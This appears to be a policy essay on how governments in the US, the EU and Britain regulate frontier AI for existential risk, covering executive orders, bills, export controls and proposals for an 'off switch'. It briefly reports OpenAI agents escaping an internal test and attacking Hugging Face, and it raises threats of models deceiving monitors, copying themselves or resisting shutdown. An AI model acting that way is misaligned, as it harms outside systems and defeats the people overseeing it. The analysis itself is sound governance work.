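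Even so, the government showed that it could act quickly. It stopped a frontier model three days after its release, and the developer complied at once. If the jailbreak had opened up a new kind of attack, that speed could have prevented great harm. A three-week false alarm may be acceptable if it comes with the ability to act on a real threat, provided officials can tell fairly soon which one they face. Here they took 18 days to lift the controls, although Axios reports that Anthropic had told them around the time of the order that other models could do the same.

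### Voluntary access and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the withdrawal, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which was meant to handle such problems by agreement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

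The order is a narrow measure against existential risk. It sets up a test for cyber capabilities but doesn't require anyone to check whether a model is misaligned or could help with biological weapons. A model that had learned to deceive its monitors could still pass.

Officials soon applied the idea to OpenAI. On June 26 the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the government had requested the limit. In Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company accepts the limit as a short-term step while officials develop a repeatable process, but argues that it should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from users and the people who defend computer networks. On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch.

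The restriction delayed GPT-5.6's broad launch by about two weeks. Officials did not publish the standard the model had to meet, so it is hard to judge what the public gained.

In the article for the Center for American Progress, Conner points to the order of events to argue that this amounts to licensing. The administration called its system voluntary, then forced one company's models off the market. Two weeks later, a second company limited its launch at the administration's request and launched more widely only once officials agreed. Conner argues that a developer that has watched this cannot treat the next request as optional. Conner made the same charge in October in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law.

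Conner works for a think tank close to the Democratic Party, but the argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the order would become an involuntary approval system, and treats the events of June as confirmation.

The administration can answer that section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing and that the action against Anthropic responded to a specific jailbreak, not to a refusal to take part in testing. That distinction is fair in principle, but it is less convincing given Bove's account, which cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily before the company received the order. One case does not establish a rule, but it gives other developers a good reason to agree when the government makes a request.

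Unlike this arrangement, an ordinary license lets an applicant read the conditions in advance and usually appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Uncertainty about the rules is also a problem. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which officials intervene company by company without stating the rules. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the proposed vetting system made some people in the industry wish for a return to Biden-style regulation, though many of them had been glad when it ended. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American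 innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Stratfor made that forecast while the restrictions were still in place. A delay of two or three weeks is unlikely to have had such an effect by itself, but repeated, unpredictable delays might.

The June order may still prove useful. In the article for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Olaizola Rosenblat considers the order's government benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order provided. If a legislature later wanted to make reviews mandatory, the tests and testers would already be in place.

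### Congress

Several members of Congress tried to replace this improvised system with a statute. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists a minimum fine of $100,000 for each day a model remained available in violation of the rules. The minimum fine for a month would be about $3 million, which is little for a company with billions in revenue.

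By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

None of this became law that month. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried and failed to advance an AI Emergency Button Act, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The negotiations had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a different bill from the one introduced in July, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican,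 objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Both senators had used a procedure called unanimous consent, which skips debate and fails if a single senator objects. The outcome is therefore almost no evidence of how many senators would vote for mandatory reviews, but it does show how easily a legislature can end up doing nothing. On the day Cruz's objection blocked binding rules, the president and six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises.

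While Congress hesitated, the executive branch acted, with fewer published rules than a statute would probably have contained. Opponents of regulation can still take some comfort from Congress's delay, because a slow legislature passes fewer bad laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to government leadership than any other law in force. Since August 2025, it has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most leading developers signed a code of practice that lists loss of control among the risks to assess, but Meta refused.

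For the first year, the European Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, its officials can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves and restrict it or remove it from the market. They can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million, which would be a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

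The EU AI Act requires companies that sell advanced models in Europe to have safety frameworks and carry out risk assessments, which adds compliance costs. Some technology companies have also withheld AI products from Europe, though they have usually blamed privacy or competition law.

The agent incidents are the Commission's first real test. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the conduct. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

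The Commission could argue that the exemption does not apply, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions and the agents were acting on real companies' systems. But the law defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an unintended escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission would have an easier case if a model was already on sale in Europe when it misbehaved in a test, because its developer would already have had duties to assess and reduce the risk.

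The exemption has a sensible purpose, since without it a university group might have to comply with product rules before it had a product. But loss of control can begin before anyone sells a model. If the lawyers are right, the strictest AI law in force would be weakest before a model is sold, which is when the most serious incident so far occurred.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has tested whether a state can acquire enough expertise to be useful without compelling anyone. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force with £100 million in funding, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and published its testing software. By the end of 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models.

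In September 2025 OpenAI said that the UK's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and that the reports had led to repairs. Government testers had found problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and OpenAI fixed them without being ordered to. This is good evidence against the claim that officials can never understand frontier AI.

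The institute's weakness is that it depends on developers for access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not let it test their models before release, despite public assurances. Cooperation has improved since then, but a developer can still refuse, or allow so little time that the tests find nothing. Most frontier developers are also American, and Conner lists as an open question whether the secret American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government could cut off the institute's access to much of what it studies.

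The institute seems to have considerable influence on British ministers. In a letter of November 29, 2026, it briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks, and Burnham asked it to publish the letter the next day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that, after conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government also pointed to £500 million in its latest budget for testing frontier models, for cyber defenses that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

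Burnham also proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

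These aims are not yet rules. The announcement does not specify who would inspect a developer or what would happen to one that refused, and G20 agreements are usually not legally binding. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and those could make the second and third aims specific enough to check. Britain can contribute tests and trained staff to such an agreement, but much less on enforcement, because it has no general law that would let it stop a frontier model at home.

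### Too much, too little, or no published rules

The cases differ in three ways that matter for existential risk: whether officials could stop a model, whether the public could read the rules, and whether the measure applied while a developer was still testing.

| Measure | Power to stop a model | Public rules | Applies during internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | Partly, through reports on internal use |
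| Order 14110 (revoked) | No | Yes | Yes, through reports on training |
| Order 14409 and its framework | Not on paper | Only the order | Only if the developer agrees |
| Export controls of June 12 | Yes | No | Only by excluding foreign staff |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No binding rules | Only if the developer agrees |

The withdrawal of Fable is the best evidence for critics who blame too much state action. Officials seem to have misread a technical report, which fits the argument from ignorance, and a political feud may have influenced them, which fits the argument from incentives. The prediction that bad measures persist was less accurate, because the controls lasted less than three weeks. Their indirect effect has lasted longer, since developers now know what the government can do to a company that resists.

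Those who think governments have done too little can point to the missed warnings at OpenAI. In the spring of 2026, no American law clearly required the company to stop a test in which agents were breaking the rules, or to tell anyone about it. Duties under EU law were in force, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The lack of published rules explains other failures better. Agreeing beforehand on a standard for the severity of jailbreaks might have prevented the dispute over Fable. Anthropic has since proposed one with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because existing models could do the same things. A government may have good reasons to keep its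 test questions secret, so that developers don't train their models to pass and attackers don't learn what to try. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, so officials could publish who decides, on what grounds, by what deadline and with what right of appeal.

Published rules don't guarantee an effective response either. The EU wrote its rules years in advance, but they may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Applying them has also been slow. The Commission was still preparing to open a formal investigation almost five months after the attack, whereas the Commerce Department acted against Fable within three days of its release. Fair procedure explains part of that delay. For a danger that develops over days, a government would need some power to act first and justify itself soon afterward.

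There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right. No catastrophe has occurred under any of these policies, but a few years without one is weak evidence that a policy is safe. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through three years without one would be 97 percent. A policy that halved the yearly risk would raise that to 98.5 percent, and nobody could observe the difference. Even at 10 percent a year, three years without a catastrophe would be more likely than not. The record can only show whether governments improved things that probably matter, such as detection, disclosure and the repair of known flaws.

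The American cases also mix several causes. The withdrawal of Fable involved a single administration, a hastily chosen legal tool and a company that was already suing the government, so it is hard to know how much of the trouble would recur elsewhere. The GPT-5.6 case helps a little, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. Officials treated OpenAI more gently but still delayed a release without publishing their standard, which suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic was not the only reason for the secrecy.

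Many supporters of government leadership want an expert agency with a clear legal power to stop a dangerous model before or after release. That policy has barely been tried. Britain has the expert agency, but without the power. The United States has used the power without a statute written for the purpose, and the EU has had both the statute and the power only since August.

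## Acting early or waiting for better evidence

A government that wants the power to stop a dangerous model has to decide when to create that power. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described why such timing is hard for any new technology. Early on, a government could easily change the technology's course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were new, for example, hardly anyone foresaw how they would affect air and cities. By the time people understood the problems, they had built suburbs where daily life required a car.

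Collingridge advised keeping mistakes small and correctable by moving in small steps and choosing flexible technologies. Like any trial and error, this fails if the first big mistake is permanent. Rules on car exhaust cleaned the air even though they came late, but no rule could reverse human extinction. A government could also do permanent harm by acting, if the powers it took to control AI let it entrench itself.

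### What waiting costs

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that acting now costs 1 and removes the risk completely. There is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real, in which case a disaster would cost 100. If the government waits, it will learn the truth. But if the risk is real, there is a 20 percent chance that it will by then be too late to act. Otherwise the government pays 1 and prevents the disaster. The expected cost of waiting is

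0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100) = 2.08.

Acting now can be better than waiting, even if the danger is probably not real. Suppose the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, acting in time causes a loss of 1, and being too late causes a loss of 100. A government that waits will act only if the danger turns out to be real. If the chance of being too late is then 5 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100) = 0.595. This is less than the loss of 1 from acting now, so the government should wait. The two choices have equal expected losses when the chance of being too late is about 9 percent, and above that the government should act now.

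Clumsy action might itself cause the disaster, perhaps by driving development into a secret military program. If the probability of this is *r*, the expected loss from acting now is 1 + 100*r*. If waiting carries a 20 percent chance of acting too late, it becomes the better choice once *r* passes about 1.1 percent. This assumes that a government that has learned the truth will not blunder. If it would be just as clumsy later, the threshold rises only to about 1.2 percent.

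Two people can therefore agree on how likely and how terrible the danger is and still disagree about what to do. Much of the dispute is about the chance of acting too late and the chance that the state itself causes a disaster. Nobody has measured either, and in the example a change of one or two percentage points in *r* can reverse the answer. The size of the risk still matters. If the risk is 50 percent likely to be real, the expected loss from waiting is 10.4, and *r* would have to exceed 9.4 percent to justify waiting.

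Acting early is also worth less if it only partly works. Suppose one country's measures would remove only half the risk, whether taken now or later, because foreign developers carry on. If *r* is zero, acting now costs 6 and waiting costs 6.08, so acting early has almost no advantage.

A government can also prepare and then wait. If preparing added a loss of 0.1 but cut the chance of being too late from 20 percent to 5 percent, the total expected loss would be 0.695, which is lower than for either acting now or waiting without preparing. Several of the most detailed proposals are attempts to find steps of this kind.

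### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett examines what could make it too late for governments to halt AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose policy researchers favor an eventual worldwide halt, but the paper covers only how governments could keep the ability to impose one.

It starts from a plan in which governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and check that other countries did the same. People could go on using existing models. The plan relies on training being easier to detect than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. Governments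 would therefore need to act before anyone trained a dangerous model, or a model that could help build one.

The plan fails if governments can't find the chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centers, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading the chips more widely, and some countries might hide chips at military sites or stockpile them if they expected a ban.

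It also fails if dangerous models stop needing many chips. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips today, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 after two years at the slowest rate, and about 28 at the fastest. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, each of which might be too small for inspectors to notice.

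Deleting a dangerous model once it has been trained may not solve the problem. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival country. If the model were published, or could copy itself from server to server, governments might have no practical way to stop people from running it.

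The remaining obstacles are political. Voters and armies may come to depend on AI, companies will have more money for lobbying, and a war between the United States and China would rule out mutual inspection. Barnett thinks companies' influence and governments' refusal of inspections can be reversed, but that an algorithmic advance or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Political disputes could therefore delay governments until one of these irreversible changes has happened.

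Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends five steps now:

1. Governments find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location.
2. They keep chip production concentrated by restricting exports of the equipment that makes chips.
3. They pay for ways to tell whether a chip is training a model or only running one.
4. They require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and protect employees who report dangers.
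5. The United States and China start exchanging information about their data centers and models.

Barnett thinks these steps would have relatively minor drawbacks today. That is plausible for the third and fourth, which resemble measures some governments have already taken. Location tracking is more intrusive, because Barnett wants chips to stop working unless their location can be verified. Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. Universities and startups would then depend more on a few large companies. China would probably resent the export restrictions in the second step, which could spoil the talks in the fifth.

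The lack of a visible point of no return is a weaker argument for acting early than it seems, because one could have made the same argument in 2015 or 2023. It justifies precautions that impose little burden at almost any time, but more burdensome measures need some evidence that the danger is close.

### Preparing to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock defend a similar strategy in *Radical Optionality*, though they don't share Barnett's interest in a halt. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend a lot on preparing to regulate well. They assume that AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form it will take. They also assume that some government oversight will become unavoidable and that building a competent agency takes years.

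One objection to leaving AI to the market starts from its military uses. Someone can think that governments overregulated nuclear power and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. If AI's military importance becomes comparable to that of nuclear weapons, the state will step in whatever its ideology, and an unprepared state will probably do so in a panic. On this view, official incompetence, which is often cited as a reason to keep governments out, is a reason to train officials.

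Winter and Bullock also reject the strict form of the precautionary principle. Some scholars defend it for extinction risks, because an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits could be infinite too, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that a ban in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states. This is a good reply to the argument from infinity, but it doesn't show which outcome is more likely. To judge that, they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. The rule is weak evidence about extinction, because if a technology had caused it, nobody would be left to record it.

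Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would cost taxpayers more than they would cost developers. Congress would give CAISI, the federal testing center, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times the funding. A reserve corps of private experts could advise officials in an emergency. Developers would report test results and security measures confidentially. Under a similar rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email officials every few months. Winter and Bullock think such spending would be worthwhile even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting it.

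They also favor conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs. For instance, a legislature could require outside evaluators' approval for further training once a model can carry out a major cyberattack by itself. Legislators could then agree on the response before they knew which company it would hurt. But the trigger is hard to measure because, Barnett warns, benchmarks often miss important abilities.

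Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, argues that experts should draft rules that have no chance of passing now, so that the rules are ready when an incident makes politicians want them. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 shows why this could help. Officials who wanted to act within days used an export rule written for another purpose, and a procedure prepared in advance might have worked better.

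Even when a government has prepared, someone still has to decide when to act. Congress had not passed a safety law more than four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although several bills were ready. If legislators don't act on the warnings they get, a better agency will do less than its supporters hope to reduce the chance of acting too late.

### An off switch and a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build an "off switch" for AI before they agree on whether to use it. The off switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development and use worldwide.

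Using it would start a halt, which could have three stages. First, governments would deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped its developer. A short pause of months or years would follow. If American developers had a large enough lead, the United States could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate. Otherwise, China would have to pause at the same time. The last stage would be a moratorium that might last for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could proceed safely.

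The report compares this with a light-touch approach, in which companies keep making the decisions while the government buys their products, perhaps requires better security, and tries to discourage racing. This approach would bring economic benefits quickly, provoke China less, and be easy to adopt because little would change. Some also hope that several competing companies would spread power more evenly than one government project, but Barnett and Scher doubt this because AI could make a few companies extremely rich.

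They rate the risks of loss of control and misuse as high under the light-touch approach and low under a halt. They see three ways a light-touch world might reach safety: the United States gains a large enough lead to impose control on everyone else, defensive technology stays ahead of new weapons, or the great powers agree to monitor each other's projects. They argue that all three require alignment to be fairly easy. They are especially doubtful about defense, because a biological weapon may be much easier to make than to stop.

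These ratings favor the halt because they apply to a halt that works. The report acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to implement, and a failed one could be worse than none if careful developers stopped while careless or secret ones continued. The report cites two partial precedents. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but substitutes were available. The Biological Weapons Convention is less encouraging, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons program. AI chips are easier to count than microbes, which would help in enforcing a halt as long as dangerous training still takes thousands of chips.

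### Bans on superintelligence

Others want a legal ban on superintelligence now. Their case fits the example above, since they think a ban would almost certainly come too late once superintelligence exists. Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, argued in PoliticsHome that such a system would resist shutdown and endanger the country that built it as much as any other. A ban may also be easiest to pass early, because nobody yet earns money from superintelligence or depends on it.

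*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill in the US Congress, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules and a way to review models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

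Their definition includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Existing models already match skilled people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and writing, so a court might find that the permanent ban covered products already on sale. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the target differently, as systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Surpassing human intelligence is a higher bar than matching it, but the category of dangerous abilities could include models that are far from superintelligent.

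The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Sobel introduced in Britain, was drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. It defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, not by intelligence alone. It covers a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody can be sure a system has that ability until somebody has built it, so the bill also restricts steps along the way. Letting AI do a substantial part of AI research without human approval at each main stage would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Training a model to get better at hacking would also be a crime in some cases, which might apply to companies that build tools to find weaknesses before attackers do.

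Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the American bill faces long odds in the Republican Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. In Britain, Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support this one but is considering narrower measures on national security. A British ban would affect at least one frontier developer, Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but it could not stop work elsewhere.

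Both bills would therefore commit their governments to seeking international agreement. Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree, since no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That reasoning holds for governments that believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but a government that expected to control it could see a decisive advantage over its rivals and would have a reason to cheat. Agreement depends, then, on evidence about alignment that scientists in different countries would accept.

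### The case for waiting

Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but he argues that early action can be useless. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time if developers had paused in 2023, and compares studying alignment in that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine of insight, and believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

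His argument is about laboratory research, and governments could have used a pause differently. If a competent agency takes years to build, a pause in 2023 might have given governments time to open one before the incidents of 2026. But they could have started building one without a pause, and mostly didn't, which suggests that lack of time was not their main problem.

Amodei's reasoning also implies that the most useful time to slow down is shortly before it is too late, because safety research becomes more informative as models become more like the dangerous ones. He fears that a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. If he is right, a government that waits for the ideal time has little room for error.

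A second argument for waiting is that early rules are often wrong and then hard to change. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. *Radical Optionality* gives a more recent example, California's vetoed SB 1047, which set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a number in a statute can become outdated. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so an outdated law may go years without being amended.

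Legislators can let an agency update the definitions, though this gives up some democratic control. They can also make a law expire unless they renew it. This would help with rules that are merely useless or expensive, but if a rule had pushed the most dangerous work into secret programs, letting it expire would not undo that.

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a more principled case for waiting. Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for a podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons are a real threat. But Ball also thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding once the public has formed a wish. Voters can ask for precautions as well as responses, though, and democracies do build fire stations before there is a fire. In *New Statement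 Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi reports that Ball also called the 2025 statement against superintelligence counterproductive and argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". The details of the two bills support that point.

The last worry is that officials given powers as a precaution will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk, so they leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, although a real emergency might call for them. They point to the government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, in which officials threatened the company with measures that a president might legitimately need against a dangerous system. Barnett and Scher likewise concede that somebody could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and hope that shared international control would prevent this.

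In the worked example, preparing and then waiting results in a loss of 0.695. If abuse of the new powers could also cause a disaster, preparing would be better than acting now only if the chance of that disaster were below about 0.3 percent, and better than simply waiting only if it were below about 1.4 percent. An agency that tests models could easily meet both limits because it gives officials little power to abuse. Chips that stop working unless an approved system confirms their location are a harder case, because whoever controls that system could also shut down the computers of a rival company or a newspaper that criticized them.

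## Who has the right to decide, and with what powers

A power to stop a model or switch off other people's chips needs a rightful holder as well as a good purpose. Many supporters of government leadership would give it to elected governments even if companies understood AI better. Their argument from legitimacy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Existential risk falls on everyone, and nobody can opt out of it.
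2. Imposing such a risk requires a decision by people who answer to everyone exposed to it.
3. Company heads answer to shareholders, while elected governments answer to voters.
4. So elected governments must decide how much risk is acceptable, even where companies know more.

An engineer may be the best judge of whether a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but whether that risk is worth taking for new medicines isn't an engineering question. A cancer patient and the parent of a healthy child might answer it differently without either making a technical mistake.

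The second premise can't mean that everyone gets a veto. Every driver puts strangers at some risk, so requiring each stranger's consent would end driving. Instead, a legislature sets speed limits on everyone's behalf, and voters can replace the legislators.

Heads of AI companies largely accept that they should not make these decisions alone. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems. In a 2025 television interview, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei replied that no one had, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions. The companies will keep making these decisions until a legislature acts.

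Dave Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. Amodei compares Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic can dismiss evaluators it invited. Karpf also doubts that they would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply.

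A legal mandate would stop Anthropic from dismissing its evaluators, but it wouldn't close the pay gap. Before the 2008 financial crisis, government examiners worked inside large American banks, earning much less than the bankers, and they didn't prevent the crisis. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators, so he and Karpf disagree less about the remedy than about who should design it.

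### Orders, pressure and votes

A statute passed after public debate is fairly clearly a democratic decision. An executive order is less clearly one, though the president is elected and voters sometimes know what orders to expect. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, so the repeal had some claim to a mandate. But nobody voted on the White House's testing framework, and voters can't hold officials to it because the White House keeps it private.

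Governments have an even weaker claim to decide when they pressure companies in private. If an official asks a company to hold back a model and the company agrees, there may be no public record of the reasons, and a court has no order to review. The White House Accord at least has public terms. But as Wheeler complained, it lets the companies define their own oversight, which leaves unelected executives to decide what an elected president's policy means.

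Executive officials could still act fast using powers granted by elected representatives. A legislature could authorize them to stop a model in an emergency, require them to publish their reasons within days, and have each order expire unless a court or the legislature confirmed it.

### One country's voters

About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. If nobody may impose an existential risk without being accountable to the people exposed to it, American voters can't approve one for the other 96 percent. The same is true of voters in any other country.

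No institution can currently decide for everyone. A treaty would come closer, but many of the governments signing it would be unelected, and people not yet born would have no representatives. Taken strictly, the second premise therefore invalidates every government's permission as well as every company's.

Supporters can argue that a government that answers to 340 million people is still more representative than a board that answers to shareholders. One nation's voters also have a better claim to refuse an existential risk than to accept it for everyone else, because allowing a dangerous model exposes foreigners to a disaster, while blocking it at home only denies them its benefits. Losing those benefits can do harm, since they may include medicines that would save lives, but other countries can still build a safer model later.

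### Control or accountability

Elected officials can set goals and let others decide how to meet them. Legislatures give central banks a goal, such as low inflation, and let unelected economists set interest rates. Similarly, a legislature could decide how much risk from AI is acceptable and let an expert agency, or even the developers, work out how to stay below that level. This answers the objection that companies know more than governments, since experts would still make the technical decisions.

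Accountability after the fact is enough for most products, but it has to come beforehand when the risk is extinction. At a minimum, someone outside the company must be able to learn about the danger and stop the company from going ahead.

A legislature could also study the risk and choose not to interfere. That choice would be as legitimate as a licensing law, because the argument is only about who decides. Congress has not clearly made such a choice, since a single senator's objection blocked mandatory safety reviews in September 2026.

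Experts who study AI risk think developers and governments share responsibility for it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. They rated the risks they knew about, out of 24, and scored each group's responsibility for a risk from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

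Developers of general-purpose AI got median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. The experts agreed on this most often for malicious use and for the safety of AI systems. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the survey grouped together, also scored 4 to 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 to 3 for responsibility but 4 to 5 for vulnerability. Developers scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

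The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carried on as before, and once on the assumption that both made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Four of the highest-rated risks came out as follows:

| Risk | Carrying on as before | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
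| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed at or above 10 percent, and none fell below 5 percent. A catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more financial damage, so these are not estimates of existential risk. They are also averages of personal beliefs, and the experts may have imagined quite different "pragmatic efforts".

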